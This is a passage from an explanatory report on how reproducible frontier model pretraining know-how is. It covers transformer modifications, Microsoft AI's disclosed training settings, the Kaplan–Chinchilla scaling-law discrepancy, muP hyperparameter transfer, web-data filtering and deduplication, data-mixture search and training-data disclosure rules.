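Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes (their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on about 23 billion tokens, without tuning each method separately, and averaged scores on 12 benchmarks. Three baseline runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six changes appeared to help, but only two still did after correcting for the number of comparisons. One of them, HybridNorm, raised the average score by 0.7 points, but at 3 billion parameters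 its training broke down with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The other, Softpick, is a one-line change that makes an attention layer ignore any token whose weight is below average. It raised the average score by 0.9 points and trained successfully at the larger size.

These experiments test whether an idea works in an unfamiliar recipe, not whether it works for its inventors. AttnRes, a design from the developers of the Kimi models, lowered performance by 6 points in Zhao and colleagues' version. The Kimi team may have settings that make it work, or it may have overestimated the benefit. A developer that reads about such an idea can't tell which without paying for its own experiments, and if the first one fails, the developer has to decide whether to keep tuning or give up.

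### Settings that Microsoft AI disclosed

Microsoft AI published many of its settings, and sometimes the reasons for them. One setting prevents a load-balancing problem that arises in mixture-of-experts models at the start of training. At that point, an attention layer hasn't yet learned to weight some tokens more than others, so it roughly averages all the tokens so far. This makes the tokens resemble one another, and the router sends too many of them to the same experts, especially in the deeper layers.

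Microsoft AI corrected an uneven distribution of tokens among experts by initialising the output of every attention layer at zero. The model then processes each token independently at first, and attention takes effect gradually during training. In the report's example, the busiest expert received about four times the average number of tokens before the change, and some experts received none. Afterwards, the busiest received about 1.6 times the average and the least busy about half. The change also improved the model's quality on the scaling ladder. An outsider who saw the original imbalance might reasonably have blamed the load-balancing penalty and spent a long time adjusting it.

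Microsoft AI also used dropout of 0.15, setting a random 15 per cent of the numbers in each layer's output to zero during training to discourage the model from relying too heavily on any of them. Microsoft AI acknowledged that such a high rate is not standard, but found that it improved results on its scaling ladder. It may have helped because some of the training data appeared several times, which raises the risk of memorisation, although Microsoft AI said only that dropout complemented its other safeguard, weight decay.

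Microsoft AI lowered the learning rate to one tenth of its peak value, instead of the one hundredth it considered more common, because the smaller reduction gave better results after reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues used the same ratio as part of an ordinary recipe. But a developer that judged its models at the end of pretraining could not discover Microsoft AI's reason for choosing it, because the comparison requires putting both models through reinforcement learning.

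Microsoft AI did not say how much the dropout or the higher final learning rate helped. A reader can copy both but has little basis for deciding which to test first.

### Scores that depend on a newline

Developers choose settings by comparing scores, so they also need to know when a score is misleading. Microsoft AI gives the example of MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Its shared instructions use Unix line endings (one invisible character), while its problem statements use Windows line endings (two). MATH, a set of mathematics problems, requires the answer inside a particular typesetting command. How well a model handles these formats depends partly on the formatting in its pretraining data. If an engineer changes how the data pipeline treats line endings, the MBPP score may change even though the model's programming ability has not. Microsoft AI saw interactions of this kind in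 many experiments and warned that they can mislead both new and experienced researchers.

Microsoft AI bases decisions about pretraining on the loss over nearly 40 private collections of text. The model always sees the correct preceding text when it predicts the next token, so one formatting slip cannot spoil the rest of an answer. But loss can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, which drops the rule that a token's attention weights must add up to one. The loss was only 2.4 per cent worse than the baseline's, but the benchmark average fell from 48 to 32 per cent. They found this mismatch mainly when they changed the output of attention, and their models were much smaller than Microsoft AI's, so both findings can be right. Neither team offers a general rule for which measure to trust for which kind of change, so the choice is a matter of judgement.

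### How far code closes the gap

Very little of this knowledge is tacit in Polanyi's strong sense, because most of it can easily be put into words, such as "divide the pixels by 255". Authors sometimes omit such details because they think them too trivial to mention, and a checklist can help with that. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced one in 2019 along with a policy on submitting code, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). A checklist helps less when authors don't know that a detail matters.

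*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) examines how much a paper conveys by itself. Raff tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at their authors' code. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, which summarises his findings, lists clear writing and readable code or pseudo-code among the features that helped. Pseudo-code was harder to work from when he had to keep turning to other sections to follow it. Authors' replies to his emails also helped, much as a telephone call helped the laser builders. Because Raff did the work alone, the results partly reflect what he already knew.

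Released code has an advantage over a written description because it includes the lines whose importance nobody has recognised. PPO results on the Atari game Breakout are good evidence of this. The final version of OpenAI's code scored about 409, and two independent libraries that closely matched its details reported about 398 and 402. RLlib, which did not set out to match those details, reported 201.

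Copying OpenAI's code still took a lot of effort. The code had changed over the years, with reported Breakout scores of 275, 114 and finally 409, so a reader first had to find out which version to copy. The ICLR Blog Track post also attributes the difficulty to the division of large projects into many files, which scatters the details. The post provides a complete Atari version in one file of 339 lines. It also includes some of the checks an experienced person would make, such as confirming that $\rho$ equals exactly 1 before the first update, since the old and new models are then the same. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) covers OpenAI's early preference-tuning code in a similar way.

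Released code helps much less once a developer wants to change something. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO scored 2,790 on the hopping robot with a small network, but only 61 with a larger network and otherwise identical settings. Each update also changed the larger model's behaviour about 34 times as much on average. They suggested that the larger network might need a different learning rate or clipping range, but the released code doesn't include the new values. Frontier developers have the same problem each time they build a larger model, so they look for rules that predict how hyperparameters should change with size.

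## Scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer

Developers once relied on experience to choose a model's size, the amount of training text and the learning rate. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft published formulas for all three. This is probably the clearest case in AI development of tacit know-how becoming codified. But the first formula for dividing compute between model size and training text was wrong, and developers followed it for about two years.

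### Dividing a compute budget

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted such equations to Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. With ample data and training time, each doubling of the parameter count lowered the loss by about 5 per cent. The balance between width and depth had little effect on the loss.

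To plan a training run, a developer also needs the six-FLOP rule:

$$C = 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. With $C$ fixed, a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data only as $C^{0.27}$. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times as large and train it on less than twice as much text.

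This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Most large models of the period trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
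| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

DeepMind built Chinchilla to test a different rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best allocation in three ways. They found that the optimal model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Chinchilla used the same training compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60.0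 per cent, and needed much less compute to run. DeepMind had also changed the optimiser and the tokenizer slightly, so the allocation may not account for the whole improvement.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Applied to GPT-3's budget, it gives

$$3.15 \times 10^{23} = 6 \times N \times 20N, \qquad N \approx 51 \text{ billion}, \quad D \approx 1 \text{ trillion}$$

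OpenAI's model was therefore more than three times too large for its compute budget, and it was trained on less than a third of the text it should have been.

Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed a formula for the loss, which gives a rough idea of what this mistake cost:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a limited model and limited training. With constants that the research organisation Epoch AI later fitted to DeepMind's results, the two penalties add up to 0.191 for GPT-3 and 0.175 for the 51-billion-parameter alternative. The difference looks trivial, but extra compute reduces the loss so slowly that a well-proportioned model could have matched GPT-3 with about 60 per cent of its compute. For Megatron-Turing NLG the figure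 is about a third. In fact, GPT-3's budget, properly divided, would have bought roughly the same loss as Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 2.7 times as much. (These are illustrations, since the constants depend on DeepMind's data and tokenizer.)

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. This was plausible, but later work found that the schedule accounted for little of the gap. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so a short run stopped while the rate was still high, and its loss was higher than it needed to be. This would make training on less data look less effective than it is.

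Porian and colleagues recreated the original set-up with models of up to 901 million parameters, and then corrected its problems one at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
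| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues had measured a raw exponent of 0.88 and reduced it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size, so the recreation's starting exponent was close to the original result.

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. This made small models look more compute-efficient than they were, which exaggerated how quickly the best model size grows with the compute budget. The warm-up had a similar effect. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which for many small models was at least as much as the best total amount of training. Those models needed extra text to get through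 it, so data needs looked too high at the small end and seemed to grow more slowly than they do.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings, the table that holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, because this made their trends cleaner. Leaving them out makes little difference at GPT-3's size, where the table holds less than half a per cent of the parameters. But one of Kaplan and colleagues' smallest models had about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in this table. Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla formula and calculated what a researcher would have found by leaving out the embeddings and studying only small models. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the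 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had published. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two explanations overlap but give different weight to each cause. Porian and colleagues found that the warm-up and the optimiser settings also mattered a good deal, although the share they attribute to each correction depends partly on the order in which they made the corrections. Both teams found that matching the learning-rate decay to each run made little difference. DeepMind had therefore corrected the rule but mostly misidentified the cause of the error.

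DeepMind's fit also had a flaw. Its third method, which used the loss formula, gave an exponent of 0.46 with an interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which is suspiciously narrow for a few hundred training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues partially reconstructed the data and refit the formula. Their constants, which Pearce and Song reproduce, imply an exponent of 0.51. For a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the original constants recommend about 150 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, while the corrected ones recommend about 310 billion and 5 trillion. The correction brings the third method closer to DeepMind's first, which gave 280 billion and 5.9 trillion for nearly the same budget.

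An outsider could have found the original error. Kaplan and colleagues published the length of the warm-up, and one of their plots showed that for many budgets the best number of training steps was close to or below that length. They also noticed that their laws contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, because data grew too slowly to support the predicted loss. They suggested that this might be the limit of what Transformers could learn from text. With hindsight, the slow growth in data was probably the mistake. Compute was not much of an obstacle to finding it, since the largest budget at which Porian and colleagues compared models was less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's. But outsiders had no reason to distrust the warm-up setting, whereas Porian and colleagues did because they already knew that the answer was wrong.

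Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both laws. On one large collection of training runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's (0.47 against 1.48), but the two errors were similar for the most distant predictions (2.32 against 2.46).

### A learning rate that carries over to larger models

Chinchilla's rule does not specify the learning rate. DeepMind used a peak rate of 0.00004 for Gopher and 0.0001 for the smaller Chinchilla, and Hoffmann and colleagues relied on existing work and rules of thumb for such choices. Trying several rates at full size would cost too much, and the best rate for a narrow model is usually too high for a wide one.

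Wider networks generally need a smaller learning rate because each unit adds up signals from every unit in the layer before it. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, even if the gradient is small. Suppose a unit receives 1,000 signals, each about 1 in size, and a training step changes each weight by 0.001. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so it moves by about 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. With 10,000 signals, the same learning rate moves the sum by about 10, which can undo what the model has learned.

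Maximal update parametrisation (muP) is a set of rules that compensates for this. When the width grows by some factor, muP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the same factor, so the total still moves by about 1. The random initial weights need a milder correction because they partly cancel out, so their sum grows only with the square root of the width. The embeddings keep their learning rate because the model looks up each token's list without adding anything up. A developer who finds that a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 512 would use 0.0005 in the hidden layers at a width of 4,096 and keep 0.004 for the embeddings.

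The muP rules come from studying what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide. Under the usual rules, its internal signals grow without limit. Under a well-known alternative, they stay steady but the network stops learning new features. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021, at first for a simple optimiser, that muP is the only scheme of this kind that avoids both problems. If a small model and a large one are both close to the same infinite-width limit, they should behave alike and have similar best settings.

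*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended the rules to Adam and tested them on language models. The team tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transferred them to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The resulting model beat OpenAI's published scores for that size, and the tuning took about 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Part of the improvement presumably came from OpenAI's original settings not being ideal. The team also released a software package, so a developer could use the rules without understanding the proof.

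muP covers only width, and a developer that scales up a model usually also makes it deeper, enlarges the batch and trains for longer. Dey and colleagues, in *Don't be lazy* (2025), presented a version called CompleteP for depth as well as width. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model adds more terms, and CompleteP shrinks each one to compensate. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, then worked out rules at Apple for batch size and length of training. A batch four times as large gives a less noisy estimate of which way to move, so the learning rate can double. A run with four times as many steps should use half the rate. The rule for longer runs rests more on experiment than the others do, and the team tested it on one dataset and with one shape of schedule.

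In Apple's main experiment, the team tuned a model with 50 million parameters, first with one set of settings for the whole model and then with separate settings for each part, 79 in all. At this size, the model with uniform settings took 2.3 times as long to reach the same loss. The team then transferred both sets to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with about 420 times the compute. The separate settings still helped, but the speed-up shrank to 27 per cent. The team did not know whether the transfer was imperfect or larger models benefit less.

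The theory assumes large models, so the small model used for tuning can also be too small. When the Apple team tuned the learning rate on a model with 58 million parameters and used it on one with 483 million, the loss was slightly worse than the best available. Tuning on a model with 136 million parameters removed nearly all of the difference. The team found this by experiment, and a developer with a different recipe would have to repeat the experiment. A developer also cannot simply extend a short run's schedule. In a search over 4,842 schedules, the best one for a short run never matched the beginning of the best one for a longer run.

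Even the published rules contained mistakes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reported that Dey and colleagues had derived the wrong rule for how Adam's small constant (the one OpenAI's PPO code set to an unusual value) should change in the embeddings. They also found that Dey and colleagues' public code used one value for all weights, against the paper's own advice. The first mistake was minor, but it made Apple's implementation fail a standard check. The Apple team also had to derive a rule for a newer component of its model that helps keep attention stable. muP's theory covers almost any architecture, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues called applying it "a non-trivial task". A developer that changes its architecture therefore needs someone who understands the derivation.

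An alternative approach needs less theory. Porian and colleagues, following DeepSeek, measured the best batch size and learning rate for a range of small models, fitted power laws to them, and used those laws to choose the values for larger ones. Their tuning runs used about as much compute as one of their scaling-law experiments.

### The scaling ladder

Microsoft AI's ladder of models runs from 365 million active parameters to 35.6 billion. The number of layers determines almost everything else about a model. Width, for example, grows in proportion to it, from 1,024 in a 12-layer model to 6,656 in a 78-layer model. To test a change, Microsoft AI trains models of several sizes with and without it, keeping the number of tokens per active parameter constant. Accepted changes become part of the baseline for the next test.

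It fits the baseline's results with

$$L = f(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how much loss extra compute can still remove and how fast, and $E$ is the loss that remains. If a model with the change reaches loss $L'$ using compute $C'$, the efficiency gain is

$$\mathrm{EG} = \frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'}$$

The numerator is the compute that the old recipe would need to reach the same loss. Suppose $A = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.15$ and $E = 1.5$, with compute measured in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The old recipe then reaches a loss of 2.00 with one unit. If the changed model reaches 1.98 with one unit, the old recipe would need $(0.5/0.48)^{1/0.15} \approx 1.31$ units to match it, so a 1 per cent lower loss is equivalent to 31 per cent more compute. This makes the ratio easier to interpret than a difference in loss. A developer can also compare the ratio at several compute budgets to see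 whether the benefit is fading as the models grow.

Microsoft AI usually compares model designs by training FLOP rather than training time, because engineers have had years to speed up established designs and timing would favour those designs. It used the method to choose the number of experts. Compared with 256 experts, 512 gave an efficiency gain of about 1.19 at the largest budget tested, and 1,024 gave 1.35. It still chose 512 because more experts would have made the model less efficient to train and serve.

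Microsoft AI runs most architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, which it describes as near the Chinchilla optimum. The original optimum of 20 tokens per parameter came from models that use every parameter for every token. Microsoft AI counts only active parameters, which are a small share of the total, and this probably explains much of the difference. Its final pretraining run used 30 trillion tokens for 34.7 billion active parameters, or about 860 tokens per active parameter.

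The final model is overtrained on purpose, because the Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a given training budget and leaves out the compute needed to serve the model. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with half the parameters of the 51-billion-parameter alternative to GPT-3 could match its loss if trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens. Training would take about 29 per cent more compute, but each token served would take half as much. At two FLOP per parameter for each token served, the smaller model would make up for the extra training compute after serving about 1.8 trillion tokens, and a popular product can serve far more than that. Testing architectures at the same ratio as the final run would be wasteful, because each test would take nearly six times as much compute at 860 tokens per parameter as at 150. This saving assumes that a change that helps in a short run will also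 help in a long one.

### What the formulas leave to judgement

Developers have to choose which loss to measure before they fit a scaling curve. Microsoft AI combines its nearly 40 private tests into one score, giving code half the weight, science and mathematics 17.5 per cent each, general knowledge 10 per cent and languages other than English 5 per cent. The result of an experiment can depend on these weights. Moving from 256 to 1,024 experts gave an efficiency gain of 1.39 on code but only 1.13 on the multilingual tests, so a developer that cared mainly about other languages might have decided that the extra experts were not worth adding. Microsoft AI published the weights, but outsiders can't reproduce the score without the private tests. A good score on next-token prediction also doesn't guarantee a good result after reinforcement learning, for which developers fit separate scaling laws.

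Small-scale results can mislead even when the measure is right. Microsoft AI warns that the benefits of new ideas often shrink as compute grows, and in one case the ranking of two data mixtures reversed between a smaller model and a larger one. Testing at more scales makes such surprises less likely, but the final model is usually larger than any its developer has tested. Hoffmann and colleagues worried that their own law might still recommend models that are too large, because their curve bent slightly at high budgets and they had only two full-size runs to check it. Deciding how many scales to test and which surprising results to recheck still takes experience.

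The ladder also needs compute. Testing one idea on Microsoft AI's six smallest models, at 150 tokens per parameter, takes about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than 1 per cent of its final pretraining run but nearly a fifth of what GPT-3 took. At 20 per cent utilisation, this is roughly 31,000 hours on one of its chips. The 8,192 chips on which Microsoft AI trained its final model could do this in about four hours. A group with 64 such chips would need nearly three weeks per idea, and some start-ups skip the ladder altogether.

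## Pretraining data mixtures and filtering

Scaling laws help a developer decide how much text to train on, but not which text. A developer starts with hundreds of billions of web pages, most of them useless for training, and reduces them to tens of trillions of tokens. Outsiders can copy much of the early work because several groups have published their methods and the resulting text. Developers are more likely to withhold the later choices, especially which sources they use and in what proportions.

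*The FineWeb Datasets* (Hugging Face, 2024) describes one of the best-known public collections, which contains about 15 trillion tokens of English web text. Microsoft AI did not train on public datasets like this one, but it described its own pipeline in unusual detail, and that pipeline uses many of the same methods.

### From web pages to text

Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away its archive of web pages, and FineWeb comes entirely from it. Microsoft AI took about 300 billion pages from the same archive but relied more on its own crawler, a program that downloads pages by following links, which had fetched about 1.2 trillion. After processing, 4.6 billion general English pages remained from its own crawl and 2.8 billion from Common Crawl. An outsider with only the public archive could therefore assemble at least a third of this text, and the share could be higher because some Common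 Crawl pages were probably removed as duplicates of pages the company already had.

The next step is to separate the text of each page from its menus, adverts and markup. Both developers used Trafilatura, a free program. It works well on ordinary prose but often loses equations and computer code, the parts developers want most. Microsoft AI therefore wrote a second extractor for pages on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This converts equations to a common format, splits the page into sections and uses a language model to select which ones to keep. The model can't add text. For Wikipedia, the company got better results from the raw markup than from cleaned text, even though the markup is about three times as long. An outsider can copy that choice immediately, but would have to write new versions of the extractors the company built by hand for particular websites.

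Microsoft AI also collected about 10 billion PDF files and kept 620 million for conversion with its parent company's text-recognition service. It found that two hidden fields in each file, which record the software that produced it, identify spam precisely. This filter is trivial to use once known, but converting hundreds of millions of files is still expensive.

Early filters mostly follow simple rules. *GneissWeb* (2025) summarises how FineWeb's developers blocked adult websites and kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English. They then applied rules from MassiveText, the dataset behind DeepMind's Gopher, to remove repetitive or badly formed text. After removing duplicates, they added all but one of the rules from C4, an older Google dataset, and some rules of their own. They trained models to test these additions, and each addition improved benchmark scores.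 The finished dataset did better than several earlier public ones, including Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI compiled for its open OLMo models.

Microsoft AI also used Gopher-style filtering rules. It tried to remove AI-written pages as well, using a proprietary detector and manual inspection of suspicious websites. Outsiders can copy the policy of removing such pages, but they can't copy the detector.

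### Removing duplicates

Most of the pages in a large crawl are copies or near-copies of others. A model that sees the same text too often tends to memorise it, and larger models suffer more because they use up the new information sooner. The table follows the pages from Microsoft AI's own crawler:

| After this step | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawling | 1.2 trillion |
| Policy, adult-content and blocklist filters | 794 billion |
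| Exact deduplication | 423 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | 190 billion (73 billion in English) |
| Quality filters, general English pages only | 4.6 billion |

Exact deduplication is easy. The software computes a short fingerprint of each page and discards pages with matching fingerprints.

Fuzzy deduplication removes pages that are nearly the same, such as two copies of a news story with different headers. The software treats each page as a set of short word sequences and defines the similarity of pages $A$ and $B$ as

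$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two pages contain 100 different word sequences between them and share 80, their similarity is 0.8, the threshold that Microsoft AI used. With 423 billion pages, there are about 9 × 10²² pairs, too many to check them all. A method called MinHash instead assigns a random-looking number to every word sequence and records only the smallest number on each page. The probability that two pages have the same smallest number equals their similarity, $J$. The software repeats this with different numberings to build a short signature for each page, then compares only pages whose signatures partly match.

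FineWeb also used MinHash, but only within each crawl, so a page that appears in two crawls can be kept twice. Microsoft AI compared text across all its sources and, when it found duplicates, kept the copy in the dataset it had ranked highest. This complicates experiments, because an engineer who improves one dataset may only be moving text into it from another. A reader who copied the method without knowing the ranking could misjudge how useful each dataset is.

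Other duplicates share little wording. For example, thousands of students have written programs to search a binary tree, and most of these programs work the same way. To find such duplicates, Microsoft AI used a small open-weight model from Alibaba that turns each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for documents of similar meaning. The company kept only a few documents from each cluster of similar documents, but did not say how many.

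### Grading what is left

Developers then grade the remaining text for quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, its developers had Meta's Llama 3 model grade pages for educational value and trained a classifier on those grades. Keeping only pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, while according to *GneissWeb* a minimum score of 2 left 5.4 trillion. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the stricter version raised the overall benchmark score by about 2 per cent and outperformed every other public dataset in the comparison.

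The stricter threshold may be wrong for a longer training run. A developer that wanted 30 trillion tokens from FineWeb-Edu alone would have to repeat it 23 times, far more than Microsoft AI's limit of eight. With the looser version, it would need fewer than six passes. The best filter therefore depends on how long the model will train, and a developer that adopts a published threshold also accepts its assumption about training length. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a public testbed for comparing filters, in which teams start from the same raw text and use the same training code.

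Microsoft AI scored pages on qualities such as factual accuracy, reasoning content and density of information. It then trained another model on those scores and discarded the lowest-scoring 70 per cent of general English pages. Seven classifiers identified science and technology subjects, and another estimated whether a page suited high school, undergraduate or graduate readers. To judge pages about programming, the company used a language model and tuned the model's instructions against about 2,000 human labels. The company named most of the qualities it scored but did not publish the classifiers or the labels, so outsiders would have to make their own.

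### Choosing the mixture

FineWeb contains only web text, so it is little help in choosing a mixture of datasets. Microsoft AI had hundreds of datasets, and the value of each depended on the others. To measure a dataset in isolation, it trained a model on text that was half from that dataset. To choose the full mixture, it trained several thousand models with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters on different mixtures and compared them on the weighted loss score that gives half its weight to code.

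To organise the search, it grouped the datasets into about ten categories. It first varied the proportions within a category, such as the balance between code files and records of changes to code, while holding each category's share of the mixture fixed. It then varied the shares while holding the proportions within each category fixed, and alternated between these two steps. On a set of graduate-level physics problems, for example, more PDFs or more mathematics from the web reduced the loss, more text from the general web made little difference, and more code did not seem to help. Finally, the company trained a few promising mixtures with about 2.8 times the compute and chose the best.

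| Source | Share of mixture | Average passes | Unique tokens (trillions) | Tokens used in training (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 2.22 | 7.4 | 16.4 |
| STEM | 15.8% | 2.17 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Web text | 14.9% | 0.55 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 5.28 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| PDFs | 4.7% | 0.53 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 1.65 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.06 | 8.1 | 0.5 |

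If Microsoft AI had sampled its sources in proportion to their size, code would have made up about a quarter of the mixture and mathematics about 1 per cent. The final weights roughly doubled the share of code and quintupled that of mathematics. No dataset could appear more than eight times, so the 300 billion tokens of mathematics could supply at most 2.4 trillion, or 8 per cent of the run. The categories partly hide some kinds of text, since a French physics article counts as STEM and not as multilingual.

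For mid-training, the company raised STEM and mathematics to 35 per cent, kept code at 55 per cent and gave everything else 10 per cent. It set the weights within each group using the OLMo team's technique of testing one source at a time in a short training run. It also set stricter limits on text that the model seemed to have memorised. It looked for memorisation by measuring how much of the recent improvement on each source came from tokens that the model already predicted with about 99 per cent confidence.

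Outsiders can copy the shares in the table, but not the weights of the individual datasets, which Microsoft AI did not publish. Repeating the search with 3,000 models of the smallest size, each trained on 100 tokens per parameter, would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, or three times what GPT-3 took. The shares also suit a developer that cares mostly about code and reasoning, and the same search with different priorities would give different shares.

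### A prediction that failed

Searches of this kind rely on the assumption that the better of two mixtures for a small model is also better for a large one. Microsoft AI found a counterexample in an earlier generation of its models while studying how the pretraining mixture affected later reinforcement learning on code and STEM problems. It compared one mixture that was about half code with another that had much more STEM text. On private STEM tests, the STEM-heavy mixture did better in models with 5 billion active parameters, as expected.

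The company then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, changing only the proportions of the data sources. The STEM-heavy model led on STEM tests at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through training and stayed ahead. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, each run took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly nine times GPT-3's compute.

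When Microsoft AI examined the losses for individual sources, it found that two sources of high-quality STEM content had more near-duplicates and less variety than its other datasets. They made up 11.8 per cent of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3 per cent of the code-heavy one, or about 2.4 trillion tokens against 60 billion. The company hypothesises that these sources helped the small model a great deal, while the large model soon had little left to learn from them. This fits the general evidence on repetition, but the two mixtures also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would change only those two sources at full size, which would require another large run.

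After this, Microsoft AI began looking at how each mixture's results changed with scale, instead of just comparing scores at one size. In the final search, the best candidate was still the best after compute was increased 2.8 times. That is a fairly small increase, however, and the final pretraining run was much larger than the test.

An outsider who had seen only the small-scale results would have chosen the wrong mixture. Someone who knew the explanation could easily check for repetitive sources, but discovering the problem took an expensive failure. Few developers publish failures like this.

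### What other developers disclose

OpenAI no longer publishes the kind of data breakdown it gave for GPT-3. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the amount of text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", names one dataset, Common Crawl, and gives no proportions. Its field for the most relevant domain names lists only categories, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services. It says that OpenAI used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and from specialised models, some of them from other companies. Microsoft AI used no text from language models in pretraining, so its recipe may be a poor guide to OpenAI's.

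The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the least transparent areas. Part of the fall may come from new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, but some established companies also became less open. The research institute Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship and that Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

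Microsoft AI gave "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons" for withholding its full list of datasets and providers. Some of these reasons would apply even to a company without rivals. Microsoft AI's agreements with data suppliers include confidentiality terms, so it may not be free to name the suppliers. A full list would also help copyright holders work out whether a developer had used their work. And a rival that learned which obscure sources were worth buying could buy them without paying for the experiments that identified them.

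### Laws that require summaries

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's data portal, gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for models already on the market.

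The form offers three ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The upper limit of the middle range is 10,000 times the lower limit. Microsoft's 30-trillion-token run would fall in the same range as GPT-6 Astra, whatever Astra's actual total is.

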